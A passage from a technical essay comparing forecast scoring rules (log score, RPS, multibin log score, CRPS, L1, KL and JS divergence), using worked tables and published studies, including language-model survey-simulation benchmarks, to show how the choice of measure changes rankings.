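The other experiment used bookmakers' odds from 39,343 real matches, converted to probabilities by removing the bookmaker's margin. For each simulated match, Wheatcroft drew one of these distributions as the truth, generated a result from it and picked a similar distribution as the rival forecast. The average difference between the two distributions over the three outcomes had to be below a limit of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1. At the two smallest limits, the log score did best, followed by the Brier score and then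 RPS. At the two larger limits, Brier and RPS generally did not differ significantly, and the log score still tended to beat both.

These results are close to what theory guarantees. The forecaster with the better log score is the one who gave the observed outcomes a higher probability. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be the right one, no rule identifies the right one more often than choosing the better log score. Real forecasters are never exactly right, and Wheatcroft leaves the comparison of imperfect forecasters largely to future work.

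The advantage can reverse there. Suppose both forecasters in the fourth match underrate the home team, and the true probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. α then does better than β on both scores in the long run. The log score separates them only on draws and away wins, which make up a fifth of the matches, while RPS also gives α credit for each home win. By the same approximation, the log score now needs nine times as many matches as RPS to tell the forecasters apart. Constantinou and Fenton's intuition that probability on a draw is "more indicative of a home win" is therefore sound when forecasters misjudge the strength of the teams, but the extra credit only adds noise when one of them has the probabilities exactly right.

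### Credit for neighbouring bins

Influenza forecasters tried to adapt the log score to give credit for near misses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a forecasting contest called FluSight. Teams gave probabilities for the timing of the flu season and for the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms, which was divided into bins 0.1 percentage points wide. The organizers took the logarithm of the total probability in the observed bin and nearby bins, a rule called the multibin log score. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes a version that counted one bin on each side. In later seasons, the organizers counted five bins on each side for the share of visits and one week on each side for timing.

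There were good reasons for this rule. A forecast within half a percentage point is accurate enough for most public health purposes, and the CDC revises its figures after the season, which can move an outcome into the next bin. But the rule is not proper. Bracher (2019) shows how a forecaster could exploit it in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*. The table gives four beliefs about which of weeks 2 to 6 will be the peak, with the best report for each and the expected scores. The scores are negative logarithms, so lower is better.

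| Honest belief | Best report | Expected score, honest | Expected score, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.270 | 0 |
| (1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12) | (0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0) | 0.447 | 0.375 |
| (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | 0.637 | 0.462 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025) | (0, 0.91, 0, 0.09, 0) | 0.417 | 0.256 |

In the third case, the best report gives no probability to week 4, the week the forecaster thinks is most likely to be the peak. In the fourth case, a forecaster who thinks the peak will probably be in week 2 does best to claim to be almost sure of week 3.

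Apart from a constant, the multibin score of a forecast equals the ordinary log score of a blurred copy, in which each bin's probability is spread evenly over itself and its neighbours. Since the ordinary log score is proper, the forecaster does best when the blurred copy is as close as possible to what they actually believe. The forecast they report therefore has to be sharper than their belief to allow for the blurring.

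RPS respects the order of the weeks without creating this incentive. In the first case, an honest forecaster expects an RPS of 0.444, and one who claims to be certain of week 4 expects 0.667.

Bracher then applied the trick to real forecasts, which a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season. The altered forecasts had better average scores on all seven quantities. For the share of visits one week ahead, the score improved from 0.30 to 0.19, equivalent to raising the probability credited to the forecasts from 74% to 83%. The altered forecasts were full of spikes and gaps and would have been of little use to a health department. Bracher doubts that any team cheated deliberately, but teams that tune their models for the best contest score could end up doing the same thing without noticing.

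Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had compared FluSight forecasts from several models, had already acknowledged that the score was improper. They argued that it measured "accuracy of practical significance" and replied to Bracher in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) report in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* that the exchange led the CDC to count only the probability in the observed bin, starting with the 2019–20 season. That made the score local again, so probability placed one bin from the observed value earned no more credit than probability placed fifty bins away.

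### The continuous version

Order came back by another route. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the numbers of deaths differed so much between places and weeks that a common set of bins wasn't practical, so a shared collection of forecasts, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, asked teams for quantiles. Bracher and Reich were both among the four authors of a guide to scoring them. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, start from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

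CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a value of x or less, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least the outcome y and 0 otherwise. CRPS is RPS with a threshold at every point on the number line, and the two are the same for whole-number outcomes. CRPS has the same units as the forecast quantity, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty.

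The weighted interval score approximates CRPS for forecasts given as quantiles. It averages the penalties for several prediction intervals and the error of the median, and it is proper. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it. An 80% interval from 40 to 100 hospital beds has a penalty of 60 if the outcome is inside, and 60 + 10 × 10 = 160 if the outcome is 110. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) shows that FluSight later adopted the score for hospital admissions.

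An example in the guide shows that the weighted interval score and the log score can rank the same two forecasts differently. One forecast has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190, far above both averages. The forecast with the lower average has a longer tail relative to its centre, so it gave 190 a little more probability and has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69 (lower is better for both scores). The forecast with the higher average is closer to the outcome and has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 in Bracher and colleagues' 2022 correction.

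If the numbers were hospital beds, a planner who used the 95th percentile to prepare for a bad week would have set aside 128 beds under the forecast centred on 80 and 118 under the other. Both are far too few, but the forecast centred on 80, which has the worse log score, would have left the hospital slightly better prepared. Bracher and colleagues cite Robert Winkler's view that local scores suit scientific inference and distance-sensitive scores suit many decisions. They add that the log score may still be the better choice where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

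## Why the three measures rank the same forecasts differently

L1, KL and JS all use the same information, the target's and the forecast's probability for each answer, but they can rank forecasts differently. In the four-answer example, forecast A scores best on L1, B on KL and C on JS. Order-aware scores can differ from all three because they also use the order of the answers. Splitting L1, KL and JS into the amounts that come from each answer shows why those three differ from one another.

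### What each answer adds to the score

The KL terms, p ln(p/q), can be negative, so each one needs q − p added to it. This leaves the total unchanged because p and q both sum to 1. The adjusted term, p ln(p/q) − p + q, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The JS term for an answer, ½[p ln(p/m) + q ln(q/m)], is never negative. The table gives L1 in its usual units and KL and JS in thousandths of a nat. Some rows differ from their total by 0.01 because of rounding.

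| | Answer 1 (50%) | Answer 2 (30%) | Answer 3 (19%) | Answer 4 (1%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, A | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| L1, B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| L1, C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| KL, A | 1.69 | 0 | 0 | 23.91 | 25.60 |
| KL, B | 11.57 | 3.75 | 5.61 | 0 | 20.94 |
| KL, C | 2.34 | 2.93 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| JS, A | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
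| JS, B | 2.78 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 0 | 5.20 |
| JS, C | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0 | 3.47 | 4.78 |

A scores better on L1 because it misplaces only four points of probability, moving them from the first answer to the fourth. Each of these two errors adds 0.04 to the L1 distance. In KL, A's error on the fourth answer adds 14 times as much as its error on the first, and twice as much as B's ten-point error on the first. B scores better on KL because all its errors are on common answers.

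C scores best on JS divergence because leaving out the fourth answer adds only 3.47, less than half of what A's surplus on that answer adds. C's errors on the two most popular answers are also small and add 1.31 in total.

Each answer adds to the score its target share multiplied by a penalty that depends only on the ratio of forecast to target. The next table lists these penalties.

| Forecast ÷ target | L1 | KL | JS | KL ÷ JS |
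|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.347 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.615 | 0.322 | 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.403 | 0.214 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.042 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.0056 | 4.2 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.0070 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.307 | 0.085 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.391 | 0.728 | 3.3 |

A gave the fourth answer five times its share, which adds 0.01 × 2.391 = 0.0239 to KL. C gave it nothing, which adds 0.01 × 0.347 = 0.0035 to JS, the most JS can add when a forecast understates an answer with a 1% share. KL has no such maximum, and once the forecast probability is very small, each further tenfold cut adds about 2.3 times the answer's share.

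When a forecast gives an answer too much probability, that answer adds between 2.9 and 4 times as much to KL as to JS, so the two measures treat such errors similarly. They differ most when a forecast gives an answer too little probability. *Measuring the Machine* reports that Google's language model PaLM gave 0.5% to the view that abortion is always justifiable, which 12% of French respondents held. That one answer adds 0.266 to KL, ten times A's whole score. It adds only 0.033 to JS, and would have added 0.042 if PaLM had given it no probability.

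The last column also shows when KL and JS must agree on which of two forecasts is better. If neither forecast gives any answer less than half its true share, KL is between 2.9 and about 4.5 times JS for both. The forecast with the lower JS must then also have the lower KL if the two JS scores differ by more than a factor of 1.6.

### When every error is small

Write x for the relative error on an answer, (q − p)/p. The adjusted KL term is then p(x − ln(1 + x)). For small x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, so the term is about px²/2, which equals (q − p)²/(2p). Adding up the answers gives

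KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ (q − p)²/p

The sum is a chi-squared divergence, which is related to the statistic in the chi-squared test. It divides each squared error by the answer's target probability, so a four-percentage-point error counts 50 times as much on a 1% answer as on a 50% answer.

For JS, the midpoint m is half as far from p as q is. Halving every error divides the sum by four, so KL(p‖m) is about a quarter of KL(p‖q). KL(q‖m) is about the same, and so is their average:

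JS(p, q) ≈ ⅛ Σ (q − p)²/p ≈ ¼ KL(p‖q)

For B, the sum is 0.0100/0.50 + 0.0025/0.30 + 0.0025/0.19 = 0.0415. Half of this is 0.0207, close to the actual KL of 0.0209, and an eighth is 0.0052, the same as the actual JS. For A, the approximation gives a KL of 0.0816, more than three times the true value, because A's relative error on the fourth answer is 4, too large for the approximation to be accurate.

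*On f-Divergences* (2018) gives a general limit for f-divergences with a smooth f, including KL and JS. As the errors shrink, the ratio of the divergence to the chi-squared divergence approaches ½f″(1), where f″(1) is 1 for KL and ¼ for JS. L1 is also an f-divergence, but its f has a corner at 1, so f″(1) does not exist. L1 shrinks in proportion to the errors, while KL and JS shrink in proportion to the squared errors.

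Shrinking all the errors in the example tenfold changes A to (0.496, 0.300, 0.190, 0.014), B to (0.490, 0.305, 0.195, 0.010) and C to (0.505, 0.296, 0.190, 0.009).

| | L1 | KL (millionths of a nat) | JS (millionths of a nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.008 | 651 | 171 |
| B | 0.020 | 207 | 52 |
| C | 0.010 | 105 | 26 |

With the smaller errors, KL and JS agree on the whole order, with C first, B second and A last. L1 still ranks A first, C second and B last. Shrinking the errors further wouldn't bring L1 into agreement with the other two, because the L1 scores would all fall by the same factor, and the KL scores would fall by nearly the same factor as each other.

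The approximation requires small relative errors, and small absolute errors are not enough. Sason (2026), in *Relative Entropy under Ordered Chi-Squared Constraints*, gives a family of yes-or-no forecasts in which the target probability of "yes" is t and the forecast probability is t·e^(−1/t). If t is 1%, the forecast probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. L1 is only 0.02 and the approximation gives a KL of 0.005, but the true KL is 0.99. As t approaches zero, L1 and the approximate KL also approach zero while the true KL approaches 1, even though the forecast never gives either outcome zero probability.

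### What the inequalities guarantee

A low KL guarantees a low L1 by Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ ½ L1². The proof takes two steps. First merge the answers into two groups, those where the target is above the forecast and all the others. Merging leaves L1 unchanged and cannot raise KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two categories. Let the first have target probability a and forecast probability b. L1 is then 2|a − b|, and the derivative of KL − 2(a − b)² with respect to b is

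(b − a) × [1/(b(1 − b)) − 4]

Since b(1 − b) is at most ¼, the bracket is never negative. The difference therefore falls until b reaches a, where it is 0, and rises afterwards.

JS has a similar lower limit. The L1 distance from p or q to the midpoint is half of L1(p, q), so Pinsker's inequality makes KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m) each at least L1²/8, and JS is their average. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) pairs this with the upper limit that follows from JS in bits never exceeding TV:

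L1²/8 ≤ JS ≤ 0.347 × L1

KL has no upper limit of this kind. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls*, a 2012 paper, notes that for every L1 distance above zero, some pair of distributions with that distance has infinite KL. In the simplest example, which Price and colleagues use, the target gives a small probability ε to an answer that the forecast gives zero. L1 is then 2ε, but KL is infinite however small ε is.

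An upper limit does exist if the forecast has a lowest probability above zero. Corander and colleagues use this one, known as the reverse Pinsker inequality:

KL ≤ L1² / (2 × the smallest forecast probability)

The table applies all these limits to the three forecasts.

| | L1 | KL | Range of KL | JS | Range of JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.0256 | 0.0032 to 0.064 | 0.0077 | 0.0008 to 0.028 |
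| B | 0.20 | 0.0209 | 0.0200 to 2.0 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 to 0.069 |
| C | 0.10 | infinite | 0.0050 upwards | 0.0048 | 0.0013 to 0.035 |

For small errors, KL is lowest for a given L1 when every answer has the same relative error. B is almost at the bottom of both its ranges because its relative errors on the three common answers are nearly equal, at 20%, 17% and 26%. A is far above the bottom because half of its misplaced probability is on an answer with a 1% share.

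Forecasts with the same L1 distance can have such different JS divergences that L1 rarely determines which of two forecasts ranks better on JS. A forecast with an L1 of 0.20 is certain to have a higher JS divergence than another forecast only if the other's L1 is below about 0.014.

The measures can rank forecasts differently even when no probability is near zero. Suppose the target is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), forecast G is (0.46, 0.45, 0.09) and forecast H is (0.55, 0.40, 0.05).

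| | L1 | KL | Range of KL | JS | Range of JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.08 | 0.0123 | 0.0032 to 0.036 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 to 0.028 |
| H | 0.10 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 to 0.100 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 to 0.035 |

Both forecasts satisfy every limit. G has the lower L1, but H's KL and JS are each less than half of G's. G puts four percentage points too many on the third answer, a relative error of 80%, whereas H is never off by more than 11%. When every forecast probability is at least 5%, the forecast with the lower L1 is guaranteed to have the lower KL only if the other forecast's L1 is at least 4.5 times as large. That factor is 1 divided by the square root of the minimum probability, so it rises to 10 when the minimum is 1%.

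Limits on relative error narrow the possible range of KL more than L1 does. Sason finds the highest KL possible given two sums of squared errors, one that divides each squared error by the target's probability and one that divides it by the forecast's. This maximum is 0.0258 for A and 0.0210 for B, and the actual KL of each forecast is within about 1% of it. C gives the fourth answer zero probability, so its second sum is infinite and its KL has no upper limit.

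A given JS also sets a minimum for KL but no maximum, because KL can be infinite at any positive JS. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) derives this minimum, which occurs when the target puts all its probability on one category. If the forecast gives that category 50%, JS is 0.216 and KL is 0.693, so every pair with a JS of 0.216 has a KL of at least 0.693. For A's JS of 0.0077, the minimum KL is 0.022, not far below its actual 0.0256.

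The measures also differ on very bad forecasts. If the answer is certain to be "yes", a forecast of 1% has an L1 of 1.98 and a JS of 0.665, while a forecast of 0.01% has an L1 of 1.9998 and a JS of 0.693. L1 and JS are both close to their maximum and hardly distinguish the two forecasts, but KL doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Pinsker's inequality also stops being useful once KL exceeds 2, because its limit on TV is then above 1, the largest value TV can take. Kuskonmaz and colleagues list an alternative, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is tighter when KL is above about 1.6. For a KL of 4.6, it limits TV to 0.995, and the actual value is 0.99.

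### How a few questions can decide an average

Contests and benchmarks usually average scores over many questions, so two measures can rank forecasters differently overall even if they agree on each question. Mean KL is the most sensitive to a single bad forecast because KL has no maximum. Suppose one forecaster has a KL of 0.020 and a JS of 0.0050 on each of 100 questions. A rival has half the KL and half the JS on 99 of them, but on the last question gives a probability of one in a billion to an answer that 10% of people choose. If the rival's other probabilities on that question are all too high by the same factor, its KL there is 1.75 and its JS is 0.036. Because of that one question, the rival's mean KL is 0.027, which is worse than 0.020, but its mean JS is 0.0028, which is still better than 0.0050.

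Published averages show the same effect. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate 100 respondents to a long-running British survey, and compared several ways of giving the models information about each person. The mean KL divergence from the real answers ranged from 2.0 for the best method to 16.0 for the worst.

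With 100 people, any answer given has a share of at least 1%, so answers found in both the real and the simulated replies can add at most ln 100, or 4.6, to a question's KL. Most of a mean KL of 16.0 must therefore come from answers that one side never gave, where a tiny number replaced the zero share. The worst methods did omit answers, so the ranking has some meaning, but the size of the gap depends heavily on that tiny number.

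A median removes the influence of extreme questions. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four language models on answers to three surveys and compared them with real groups of respondents, such as people of one age, sex and region. They took medians over thousands of question-group pairs, including 18,270 from the General Social Survey. On respondents held out of training, the median TV, JS and smoothed KL all fell for every model on every survey. The median TV was between 0.38 and 0.80 before training and between 0.19 and 0.28 after. When forecasts improve that much, the measures are unlikely to disagree about which forecasts are better.

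The median can hide large errors. On 100 questions, a forecaster's 49 worst scores could become arbitrarily worse without changing it. The mean KL, unlike the median, can be interpreted as the average evidence against the forecaster from one reply to a randomly chosen question. The rival in the example would have the worse mean KL because of its very bad score on one question. Reporting both the mean and the median shows whether a few questions are responsible for a result.

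### Squares, roots and weights

A mean of JS divergences can disagree with a mean of JS distances, as in the earlier example with divergences of 0 and 0.022 against 0.010 and 0.010. The distance is the square root of the divergence, so a single large miss counts for less in the mean distance. Divergences of 0 and s beat two divergences of c on mean divergence if s is below 2c, and on mean distance if s is below 4c. The two rankings therefore differ when s is between 2c and 4c.

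L1 and KL can disagree for the same reason. For example, on two yes-or-no questions where the public is evenly split, one forecaster might get the first exactly right and miss the second by 20 points, while another misses both by 12 points. On either question alone, every measure gives the better score to the forecast closer to 50%.

| Errors | Mean L1 | Mean KL | Mean JS | Mean JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
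| 0 and 20 points | 0.20 | 0.0436 | 0.0105 | 0.072 |
| 12 and 12 points | 0.24 | 0.0297 | 0.0073 | 0.086 |

KL and JS divergence grow roughly with the square of the error, so their averages favour the forecaster who avoids large misses. L1 and the JS distance grow roughly in proportion to the error, so their averages favour the forecaster with less total error. Someone who will act on every forecast separately, with losses proportional to the error, should prefer average L1, but someone for whom one large mistake does more harm than several small ones has a reason to average KL or JS divergence.

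Averaging also gives some questions more influence than others, even when the scorer counts each question once. A forecast that gives an answer half its true share has an L1 of 0.50 and a KL of 0.144 if the true share is 50%, but an L1 of 0.01 and a KL of 0.0019 if the true share is 1%. The same relative mistake therefore counts 50 times as much for the common answer under L1, and 74 times as much under KL. Although KL is sensitive to ratios, questions about rare answers barely affect its average unless the forecast is wrong by a large factor.

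The problem is worse for scores that have units. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) considers two normally distributed quantities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The average CRPS, the continuous version of RPS, is much more sensitive to relative errors in the second quantity, so a model that predicts the second better will probably get the better average even if it is much worse on the first. The log score is equally sensitive to relative errors in both. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes that an average of proper scores is still proper, so the unequal weighting gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. But no forecaster is perfect, so the weights can determine who gets the best average score. In the swimming example, the Wasserstein-1 scores ranged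 from 3.2 to 14.6 days a year. If they were averaged with scores for the number of children in a household, the household question would have almost no influence.

Unequal weights are sometimes right. Bolin and Wallin give the example of predicting cases of a disease in areas with different populations, where weighting each area equally would make a person in a small area count for more than a person in a large area. The scorer has to decide whether to give equal weight to each question, each respondent or each unit of the quantity.

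Dividing the score on each question by a baseline's score on that question changes the weights again. Suppose a uniform forecast has a KL of 0.50 on one question and 0.02 on another. One forecaster scores 0.10 and 0.01, and another scores 0.08 and 0.02. The second has the better mean, 0.050 against 0.055. After dividing by the uniform forecast's scores, the first forecaster averages 0.35 and the second 0.58, so the first ranks higher. The second question now has more weight because the uniform forecast was nearly right on it. Dividing both means by the uniform forecast's mean, as the SimBench benchmark does with TV, doesn't change the ranking. Bolin and Wallin warn that scores relative to a baseline are generally improper, even when the original score is proper.

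## How often the choice of measure changes a real ranking

The forecasts A, B and C are invented, and their errors are unusually awkward. In published comparisons of real systems, TV (half of L1, so it gives the same ranking) and JS usually rank the systems in almost the same order. KL can reorder most of a leaderboard, and Wasserstein-1 can change whether a system beats a trivial baseline. This evidence is limited because few researchers have scored the same forecasts with several measures, and most of those did it as a side check.

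### A contest rescored

LeWiDi, a contest in predicting how annotators disagree, used cross-entropy as its main score in 2023. Its four datasets had yes-or-no labels, such as whether a text is hate speech or misogynistic. Rizzi and colleagues rescored the 2023 entries with L1, Euclidean distance and JS. They ranked the teams again under each measure, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check which teams differed significantly, and averaged the results over the four datasets.

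| Measures compared | Teams that changed rank | Average change in places |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and L1 | 79% | 2.1 |
| Cross-entropy and JS | 75% | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy and Euclidean | 73% | 2.0 |
| JS and Euclidean | 23% | 0.4 |
| L1 and JS | 21% | 0.4 |
| L1 and Euclidean | 2% | 0.1 |

The average change must include teams that did not change rank, since a team that changes rank moves at least one place. So the 21% of teams that changed rank between L1 and JS moved about two places on average, and the 79% that changed rank between cross-entropy and L1 moved nearly three. The cross-entropy results also hold for KL if zeros are treated the same way, because every team forecast the same texts.

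Euclidean distance is proportional to L1 when there are two categories, so the 2% in the last row can't be a real disagreement and probably comes from rounding or ties. The two distances also count as one measure here, so cross-entropy disagreed with two measures, not three.

Cross-entropy can reverse a ranking that L1 and JS agree on. For example, suppose five annotators label each text, and they all agree on 80% of the texts and split three to two on the rest. One system assigns 99.9% probability to the majority label on every text, and another assigns it 90%.

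| | L1 | JS | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 99.9% | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.42 |
| Always 90% | 0.28 | 0.041 | 0.15 |

The confident system scores better on L1 and JS because it is almost exactly right on the 80% of texts where the annotators agree. It scores worse on KL because, on the other 20%, it assigns a probability of 0.1% to a label that 40% of annotators chose. Neither system can distinguish controversial texts from the rest, so the rankings differ only because of how much each measure favors confidence.

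LeWiDi switched from cross-entropy to L1 and a Wasserstein distance in 2025, after this analysis. The re-ranking shows that the change would have mattered in 2023, but it can't show that the L1 order was better. The case for L1 rests on the properties that Rizzi and colleagues think a score should have. They report that the effect on the leaderboard varied with the dataset's entropy, and that they had only one contest to test.

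### What a correlation of 0.92 allows

TV and JS agree much more closely with each other. Hu and colleagues, who built the SimBench benchmark, checked their choice of TV by also computing JS for eight language models. They report a correlation of 0.92 between the two measures and conclude that they rank models consistently. The average scores are below, and lower is better.

| | TV | JS | Rank on TV | Rank on JS |
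|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.057 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.195 | 0.060 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.209 | 0.070 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.211 | 0.069 | 4 | 3 (tied) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.216 | 0.069 | 5 | 3 (tied) |
| o4-mini, high effort | 0.225 | 0.079 | 6 | 6 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 0.230 | 0.082 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.231 | 0.085 | 8 | 8 |

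Switching from TV to JS reverses the order of two of the 28 pairs of models, because GPT-4.1 beats both DeepSeek models on TV and loses to both on JS. That is only 7% of the pairs, but three of the eight models change rank. LeWiDi's percentages count teams, so they would look smaller if they counted pairs.

Correlation is a poor guide to how many pairs of models swap places, because it depends largely on the gap between the best and worst models. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, they rank a share arccos(r)/π of all pairs of models in opposite orders. That is 13% of pairs for a correlation of 0.92 and 6% for 0.98. The eight pairs of averages in the table have a correlation of 0.98, which fits the two swaps. The published correlation is 0.92, so it was probably computed from finer data, such as scores on single questions.

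The swap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 is hardly a disagreement between the measures. Their SimBench scores, which are based on TV, are 34.55 and 34.52, and the difference is not statistically significant. On TV itself, DeepSeek-R1 is ahead by 0.001 on the half of the benchmark about broad populations, and GPT-4.1 is ahead by 0.006 on the half about demographic groups. The swap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 is a clearer disagreement. GPT-4.1 leads by 1.66 points on the SimBench score, about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, but trails slightly on JS.

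Rescaling a measure can change a ranking, just as replacing it can. The SimBench score divides each model's TV by a uniform forecast's TV, and that divisor differs across the benchmark's 20 datasets. Llama 3.1 405B beats the low-effort o4-mini on the SimBench score, 28.40 to 27.77, but does slightly worse on plain TV, 0.231 to 0.230, where lower is better.

Kurniawan and colleagues found correlations in the same range, 0.92 to 0.98, between overlap (1 − TV) and 1 − JS on random vectors. They calculated each correlation across 500 sets of 1,000 targets and 1,000 forecasts. By the normal approximation, the two scores would put 6% to 13% of pairs of sets in opposite orders.

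However, each simulated forecast is independent of its target, so the 500 sets differ only by chance, while real competitors differ in skill and in how confident they are. The simulation shows that the formulas behave alike on typical vectors, but not that they give the same winner.

### What the lawyers preferred

Kurniawan and colleagues asked people which measure to trust when two disagree, because agreement between measures doesn't settle that question. Their data came from Justice Connect, an Australian legal charity, and consisted of about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems by people seeking help. An average of 5.5 lawyers marked which of 33 areas of law applied to each description. The researchers trained two language models, RoBERTa and the much larger Llama 3 8B, in 13 ways to predict the share of lawyers who would choose each area.

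Eighteen practising lawyers compared the results. Each lawyer read a problem and chose the relevant areas before seeing the predictions of two training methods, then picked the more accurate one, both or neither. The lawyers made about 1,200 judgements on 445 problems. The rank centrality algorithm turned these judgements into a score for each method, with higher scores for methods that beat other high-scoring methods. The researchers calculated how well each measure's scores correlated with the lawyers' scores across the 13 methods.

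| | RoBERTa | p-value | Llama 3 8B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 (based on L1) | 0.804 | 0.001 | 0.343 | 0.249 |
| 1 − JS | 0.674 | 0.005 | 0.539 | 0.070 |
| Micro F1 (areas above 50% only) | 0.787 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.984 |
| Correlation of entropies | 0.339 | 0.281 | 0.125 | 0.689 |

A lawyer can mark several areas, so the shares for one problem don't sum to 1. Soft micro F1 deals with this by dividing the total L1 error by the total of all predicted and actual shares and subtracting the result from 1. When the shares sum to 1, soft micro F1 equals the overlap. JS is the average over 33 yes-or-no questions, one for each area.

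The L1-based score matched the lawyers best for RoBERTa, and JS matched them best for Llama. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that both are good measures, but the data can't show which is better. With 13 methods, RoBERTa's correlations of 0.804 and 0.674 have 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.45 to 0.94 and 0.20 to 0.89. None of the Llama correlations is significant. Kurniawan and colleagues also warn that they used a single, private dataset and that their findings may not carry over to questions where people choose only one answer.

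The study's design keeps it from testing KL. The lawyers saw only the areas that a method gave a probability above 0.1, so they could not object when a method gave 0.001 to an area that should have had 0.05. The researchers also left out KL and cross-entropy because they expected them to correlate highly with JS or with the correlation of entropies. The LeWiDi results cast doubt on that expectation, since 75% of the teams changed rank between cross-entropy and JS.

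### Rare answers and ordered answers

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, also found that JS disagreed with a measure that is sensitive to rare answers. They asked six language models to reproduce the results of a published survey of 20 practitioners who triage security alarms. Each model simulated the whole group ten times. All the models looked close to the real answers on JS, but chi-square divergence gave what the researchers call a "markedly different ranking" and showed large mismatches for most models.

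They attribute the difference to rare options, to which the models gave too much probability. Chi-square divides each squared error by the real share. If a model gives 15% to an option that 5% of practitioners chose, it adds 0.2 to chi-square, while the same ten-point error on an option that half of them chose adds 0.02. The error on the rare option counts ten times as much in chi-square and about six times as much in JS (0.0131 against 0.0023). If nobody chose the option that the model gave 15%, chi-square is infinite, while JS increases by only 0.052.

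JS and chi-square rank forecasts similarly when relative errors are small, so the different ranking suggests that the models' relative errors were large. But with 20 respondents, one person's reply decides whether an option has a share of 5% or zero, so some of those errors may come from sampling noise in the survey.

The order of the answers matters in a different way in *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026). The paper used both TV and Wasserstein-1 to score language models on 59 economics questions, each with four ordered answers, from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans. It compared three base models, trained only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to act as assistants. The target was the answers of either the whole population or one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants.

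In one task, called emulation, each model answered every question 100 times as a survey participant, and another model sorted the replies into the four options. The base model did better than its assistant version on both measures in all 21 comparisons (three pairs of models and seven populations), by wide margins. For Qwen3-14B, the TV was 0.263 for the base version and 0.458 for the assistant version, and the Wasserstein-1 distances were 0.457 and 0.703.

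The base models beat a uniform forecast in 20 of the 21 comparisons on Wasserstein-1, but in only 11 on TV. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model was slightly worse than uniform on TV (0.274 against 0.271) and much better on Wasserstein-1 (0.443 against 0.582). It misplaced about as much probability as the uniform forecast did, but put it closer to the answers people gave.

In the other task, estimation, the models stated the percentages directly, and the assistant versions generally did better. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo pair, whose average scores were almost equal. The base version scored better on TV (0.278 against 0.285) and the assistant version on Wasserstein-1 (0.603 against 0.605). Across the 21 separate comparisons, the better version depended on the measure only twice, both times for very conservative respondents.

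### The winner that misses the favourite

Łajewska and colleagues used several measures to score simulated answers to four surveys. On each survey, they compared three groups of simulated respondents, based on other survey data, film reviews or shopping histories, with three baselines that ignore the question: a bell-shaped forecast, a random one and a uniform one.

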